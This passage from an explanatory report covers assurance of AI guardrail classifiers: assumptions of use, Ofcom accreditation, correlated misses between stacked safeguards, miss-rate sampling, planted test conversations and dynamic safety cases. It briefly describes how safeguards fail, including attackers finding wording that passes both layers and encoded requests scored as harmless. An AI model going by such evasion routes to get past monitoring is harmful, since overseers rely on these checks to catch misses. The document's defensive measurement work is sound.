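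The acceptable error rate also depends on the size of the service. Ofcom's *Technology Notices Accreditation Feasibility Study* (2025), which was written by the consultancy PUBLIC and does not state Ofcom's own views, reports an interviewee's example of a tool with 97% accuracy. The tool might be acceptable for a small service with active human moderators but not for a large platform. A 3% error rate means 30 mistakes a day on a service with 1,000 daily items, which a moderator could correct, but 3 million on a platform with 100 million.

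### Safety elements out of context

Carmakers have a procedure for using parts whose suppliers did not know which vehicle they would go into. ISO 26262, the international standard for functional safety in road vehicles, calls such a part a "safety element out of context". A microcontroller is a typical example. The procedure has four steps:

1. The supplier assumes what the vehicle will require of the chip and what the rest of the vehicle will provide, such as a separate circuit that restarts the chip if it freezes.
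2. The supplier develops and tests the chip against these assumptions, and lists them for customers.
3. The carmaker, as the integrator, checks each assumption against the actual vehicle and shows that it holds.
4. If an assumption doesn't hold, the carmaker changes the vehicle, the supplier changes the chip, or they show that the difference does not affect safety.

A guardrail's assumptions of use work the same way. The vendor writes them, and the deploying company has to provide the evidence:

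| Assumption of use | Evidence from the deploying company |
|---|---|
| **Every request and answer passes through the guardrail** | A comparison of the guardrail's log with the assistant's, with no unmatched entries |
| **The system blocks the conversation if the guardrail fails to respond** | A test with the guardrail switched off |
| **Conversations are in English and contain only text** | A count of other languages and file types in live traffic |
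| **The vendor's content policy covers the harms that matter** | A comparison of the two companies' policies, with examples of each difference |
| **Users send at most 100 harmful conversations a day** | An estimate from a random sample, with its margin of error |

If 4% of the supplier's conversations were in Spanish, the supplier could not apply the English test result to them. It could send them to a different guardrail, pay for a Spanish test or refuse to answer in Spanish.

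Unlike a carmaker, which can add a circuit to make an assumption true, a company that deploys a guardrail cannot make its users write like the people in a test set. A vendor could also protect itself with an assumption such as "users do not try to deceive the guardrail", which no deploying company could show to be true. An assessor should reject any assumption that the deploying company has no practical way to check.

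### How Ofcom decides whether a product suits a service

Ofcom also accredits detection products before it knows which service will use them, but it makes the later decision about suitability itself. Under the *Online Safety Act 2023*, Ofcom must obtain a report from a "skilled person" and send the company a warning notice before it can require the company to use a product. Ofcom says the report may cover how common the illegal content is on the service, what systems the company already uses to find it and where the accredited product could fit. If the company's own tools already work well, Ofcom thinks a notice is unlikely to be necessary. It also wouldn't automatically require the same product on two services with very similar problems.

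The Act lets a company use an accredited product alone or together with human moderators, and this choice changes the effect of the product's errors. Suppose a product wrongly flags 1,000 lawful posts a day. A service that deletes flagged posts automatically would remove all 1,000, but if moderators checked them first and corrected 95% of the mistakes, it would remove only 50.

When a company buys a guardrail voluntarily, Ofcom does not do this assessment for it. The company has to act as both the carmaker and the skilled person, and record its reasoning in the safety case for its own service.

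### When two safeguards miss the same conversation

Many companies put a second safeguard behind the guardrail, such as another classifier or the main model's trained refusals. A harmful request then succeeds only if both miss it. If their miss rates are p₁ and p₂, and the correlation between their misses is ρ, the joint miss rate is:

joint miss rate = p₁ · p₂ + ρ · √[p₁(1 − p₁) · p₂(1 − p₂)]

If each misses 5% of harmful conversations and their misses are independent (ρ = 0), the joint miss rate is 0.25%. If the correlation is 0.3, the joint rate is 0.25% + 0.3 × 4.75%, or about 1.7%, so a seemingly modest correlation lets almost seven times as many harmful conversations through.

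To measure the correlation, a tester runs both safeguards on the same harmful conversations and counts how often they fail together. These invented results are for 2,000 conversations:

| | B blocks | B misses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A blocks** | 1,834 | 66 | 1,900 |
| **A misses** | 66 | 34 | 100 |
| **Total** | 1,900 | 100 | 2,000 |

The correlation is (34 × 1,834 − 66 × 66) / √(100 × 1,900 × 100 × 1,900), or about 0.3. The third row is easier to interpret. B misses 5% of all harmful conversations but 34% of those that A missed, which are the only ones where a second layer can help. Live logs lack the data for this table if B never receives the conversations that A blocks, so the test has to send every conversation to both.

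The deploying company can use the joint count directly in the safety case. Thirty-four joint misses in 2,000 conversations give a joint miss rate of 1.7%, with a 95% upper confidence bound of about 2.3%. The correlation is more useful for choosing a second safeguard, because it shows how much of that safeguard's benefit is lost to shared failures.

Cognetti and Krishnamachari's experiment with Jev allows a rough check on real data. Without Jev, the small language model answered 73% of all the harmful prompts and 77% of the 22 that Jev missed. The prompts Jev missed were therefore about as hard for the model to refuse as the full set, though 22 prompts are too few to be sure.

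Two classifiers that learned from similar data are likely to share more failures than that. Developers often train on the same public datasets, start from the same open models or use one language model to label examples for several products. A kind of fraud that is missing from the shared data will be unfamiliar to every classifier trained on it. The agreement among Ray's panel of models from seven vendors suggests that buying from a different vendor may not help much.

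A second safeguard is more likely to catch what the first missed if it has different information. For example, an output guard can detect a dangerous answer to an innocent-looking request, and a system that checks account histories can detect someone asking for a recipe one ingredient at a time. Neither is guaranteed to fail independently of the first, so the company still has to test the combination. The National Crime Agency similarly suggested to Ofcom that it may need to assess whole processes, because several tools together can affect the result.

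The joint rate also holds only for conversations like those in the test. An attacker who can query both safeguards will look for a wording that passes both. A second safeguard adds false blocks. If each blocks 0.1% of harmless conversations and either can stop a conversation, together they block between 0.1% and 0.2%.

### Why blocked conversations don't reveal misses

Once the guardrail is in service, the company can review the conversations it blocked to see how many blocks were mistakes, but this review won't find the harmful conversations that the guardrail let through.

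Automatic dashboards have the same limitation. Ofcom may ask applicants for evidence of real-time dashboards and alerts that track accuracy, but software cannot calculate accuracy without correct labels. It can count blocks, but that number would barely change if the guardrail failed badly. In the example, the guardrail blocks about 1,099 conversations a day, of which 99 are harmful. If it started missing half of those 99, it would still block about 1,050. The daily total varies by about 33 in either direction by chance, so nobody would be likely to notice the drop.

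Reviewing a random sample of all conversations is one remedy, but it takes a lot of labor. At the certified limit, the guardrail misses about one harmful conversation in every million conversations overall. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher, reviewers would have to read about 3 million conversations without finding a miss. At two minutes each, this would take 100,000 hours, or more than 50 people working for a year. Nearly all of that time would go to harmless conversations, because the sample would contain only about 300 harmful ones, roughly as many as in a 299-item zero-failure test.

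### Sampling by score

Reviewers can find misses faster by concentrating on allowed conversations that scored just below the threshold. They choose a larger share of these than of the low-scoring ones, then divide the number of misses found in each band by the share reviewed. A month's review of the example guardrail might produce these results:

| Score | Conversations allowed | Reviewed | Misses found | Estimated misses | 95% confidence bound |
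|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0.30 to 0.62** | 60,000 | 6,000 | 2 | 20 | 63 |
| **0.05 to 0.30** | 900,000 | 9,000 | 0 | 0 | 300 |
| **Below 0.05** | 29,000,000 | 10,000 | 0 | 0 | 8,700 |

The best estimate is 20 misses, fewer than the 30 a month the claim allows. But the lowest band could contain thousands of misses. If there were 8,700, the miss rate would be almost 75%, because the guardrail correctly blocks about 3,000 harmful conversations a month.

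A miss rate that high would be surprising after a good certification test, but the review alone cannot rule it out. Sampling by score is good at finding doubtful cases but poor at finding confident mistakes, such as an encoded request that the guardrail treats as nonsense and scores at 0.01.

A second detector with a different design can search the conversations that the guardrail scored low. Suppose the detector also runs on the rest of the traffic, and reviewers confirm that 1,000 of the conversations it flags are harmful. If the guardrail allowed 15 of those, its estimated miss rate is 1.5%. The true rate will be higher if the detector misses the same conversations as the guardrail.

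### Planted conversations and user reports

The company can also plant known harmful conversations in live traffic, using accounts that look ordinary. This tests the whole system, including timeouts, settings and any routes that bypass the guardrail.

Ten planted conversations a day give 300 a month, enough for a useful alarm. If the alarm goes off at seven misses in a month, a guardrail with a 1% miss rate would set it off by chance in about 3% of months, while one whose miss rate has risen to 5% would set it off in more than 99%.

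Planted conversations cover only the harms their writers thought of. They become less useful if the developer can recognise the test accounts or retrains the guardrail on live traffic that includes them. Testers therefore need to write new ones regularly and keep them out of the training data. Testers also have to exclude planted conversations from the harm statistics and destroy any dangerous answers they receive.

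User reports can reveal problems that nobody planned for, but they include far more false blocks than misses, because a person who wanted a harmful answer and got one has no reason to complain. An operator who relies only on these reports may therefore keep raising the threshold for blocking. Rewards for reporting successful attacks correct some of this bias, as long as attackers can't earn more by selling the attacks. Reports from police, researchers and victims can also help, though they may arrive months after the conversation.

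### Changes that make the evidence out of date

A certificate applies to a specific version of a guardrail and its settings, but the miss rate can change even when the guardrail stays the same. The table lists common changes and the evidence that the developer or the deploying company should renew after each one.

| Change | What may no longer hold | Evidence to renew |
|---|---|---|
| **Retrained guardrail** | All measured error rates | Fresh tests of both rates, regression tests and a red-team retest |
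| **Higher threshold** | Miss rate and resistance to attacks | Fresh miss-rate test and replay of known attacks |
| **Lower threshold** | False-block rate | Fresh false-block test |
| **New content policy** | Labels | Relabelled test set and both error rates |
| **New main model** | Output guard's error rates, joint miss rate and the harm each miss can cause | Tests on the new model's answers, a joint test and a new risk assessment |
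| **New language, file type or tool** | Operating conditions | Test conversations for each addition |
| **Changes to surrounding software** | Blocking on failure and the absence of a bypass | Failure tests, log comparison and any formal proof |
| **New chips or numerical precision** | Identical verdicts on identical text | Replay of stored conversations, with scores compared |
| **Different mix of traffic** | Weights for each topic | New random sample and recalculated rates |
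| **Newly published attack** | Claim about attackers' effort | Test of the attack and its variants, then a wider red-team exercise if it works |
| **No known change for a year** | Resemblance between test data and live traffic | Fresh test conversations from recent traffic |

Replacing the main model is the easiest of these changes to overlook, because the guardrail's version number stays the same. With a more capable model, a miss that used to produce a useless answer can cause a serious incident. The new model may also write in a style the output guard was not trained or tested on.

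Regression tests compare an update with the previous version on the same stored conversations. They can reveal new failures that the overall miss rate would hide. For example, both versions might miss 10 of 2,000 harmful conversations, but the old version caught eight of the conversations that the new one misses. If all eight contain pasted code, the update has probably introduced a weakness in handling pasted code.

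A regression test can justify rejecting an update, but certification still requires conversations that the developer has not seen.

A guardrail can change after release. Anthropic, for example, retrained its biology classifier for Fable 5 after launch to divert about 85% fewer requests. The old classifier's miss rate is almost no evidence of the new one's, because a classifier that stops nearly all requests will miss very few harmful ones. Suppose the old version diverted 10,000 requests a day and the new one allows 8,500 of them through. If 1 in 10,000 of those 8,500 were seriously harmful, Fable 5 would receive almost one more seriously harmful request a day.

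### How long accreditation should last

Ofcom consulted on a four-year accreditation period. CELCIS, a centre for children's care and protection, thought this was quite long, because technology accredited two or three years earlier might no longer be fit for purpose. It welcomed companies being able to apply again sooner. A guardrail whose miss rate started at 0.5% and rose by 0.02 percentage points a month would reach the 1% limit after 25 months, with 23 months left on a four-year certificate.

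There are practical reasons for a long accreditation period. A Technology Notice can last up to three years, so a company could still be required to use a product after a one-year accreditation had expired. Some of PUBLIC's interviewees also feared that full annual reassessment would discourage small developers from applying.

Ofcom's feasibility study describes a compromise that ties accreditation to a version. A significantly updated version would need to be accredited again before Ofcom could require its use, while the original would keep its accreditation until the end of the period. Deciding which updates are significant is difficult. Cyacomb asked for guidance, but Ofcom has left the question until it sets up the scheme.

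An update to a guardrail should count as significant if it could change a verdict or the route by which an answer reaches the user. The number of changed lines of code would be a poor test, because raising the threshold from 0.62 to 0.80 changes only one number but could double the miss rate. A complete redesign of the settings page might not change any verdicts.

Ofcom's draft questions are also a problem for products that change often. Ofcom suggests full marks for detailed long-term studies of performance, preferably lasting more than a year, and only one point out of five for studies shorter than six months. A developer who retrains a guardrail every month can never have a year of results for one version. The developer's records can show that past updates have usually worked, which supports trust in the process but does not measure the current miss rate. The application form also includes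 a log of significant changes since the last accreditation, so an assessor can at least see how much of the old evidence is still relevant.

### The FDA's plans for future changes

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets makers of medical devices get approval for some changes in advance. Congress gave it this power in 2022, and the agency published final guidance for AI-enabled devices in December 2024. A predetermined change control plan has three parts:

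- a description of the planned changes
- a protocol for developing, testing and releasing them
- an assessment of their benefits and risks, and of how the protocol controls the risks

If the FDA authorises the plan along with the device, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application, as long as it follows the protocol and the device keeps its intended use. A change outside the plan may need a new application.

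A plan for the example guardrail could allow monthly retraining on newly found attacks and any threshold from 0.55 to 0.62. Each new version would have to miss no more than one of 473 unseen harmful conversations, which would show with 95% confidence that its miss rate is within the 1% limit. It would also have to pass a false-block test and a regression test. A new language or content policy would fall outside the plan and require a new assessment.

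Twelve monthly tests would use 5,676 harmful conversations a year and increase the risk of wrongly passing at least one version. If every monthly version had a miss rate of 1%, there would be about a 46% chance that at least one of them passed during the year. The certifier should therefore look at results over several versions as well as the latest one.

Planning changes in advance is harder for a guardrail than for most medical devices because attackers adapt to each update. When someone publishes a working attack, waiting for a full test would leave users exposed to a known danger. The plan could therefore let the developer make emergency changes before testing them if they only add blocks, such as a lower threshold or a new blocking rule. These changes cannot raise the miss rate if the developer installs them correctly. The developer would have to measure the false-block rate within a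 few days and remove or formally approve the change by a fixed date.

### Safety cases that respond to live data

A change plan covers updates that the developer chooses to make, while a dynamic safety case also responds to unplanned events. In *Dynamic Safety Cases for Frontier AI* (2024), Cârlan, Gomez and colleagues propose software that connects the claims in a safety case to live measurements called safety performance indicators. They take the idea from UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous vehicles. When an indicator crosses its limit, the software shows which claims need review.

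For the example guardrail, the indicators could include:

| Indicator | Limit | Claim to review |
|---|---|---|
| **Planted harmful conversations missed in a month** | 6 of 300 | The miss rate is at most 1% |
| **Answers released without a matching allow verdict** | 0 | Nothing bypasses the guardrail |
| **Conversations in languages other than English** | 1% | The test data represent live traffic |
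| **Time since the last red-team exercise** | 6 months | Attackers need the stated effort |

A safety case that the company checks against live traffic is much more useful than one nobody consults until the certificate expires. When the share of Spanish conversations rises from 0.5% to 4%, for example, the company learns at once which part of its argument has weakened.

An alert has no effect unless someone is responsible for acting on it. Each indicator needs a named person with a deadline and the authority to lower the threshold, restrict the service or switch it off. The software can automatically mark a claim in the safety case as unsupported, but a person should decide whether to restore it. Otherwise, the miss rate could drift above 1% and return to 0.9% by chance the next month, and the alert would clear without anyone finding the cause.

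The indicators also reflect only what the company measures. If a new kind of harmful request scores 0.01 and does not appear among the planted conversations, every indicator can stay within its limit while the guardrail misses every such request. The company therefore needs periodic random samples and red-team exercises, even after a year without an alert.
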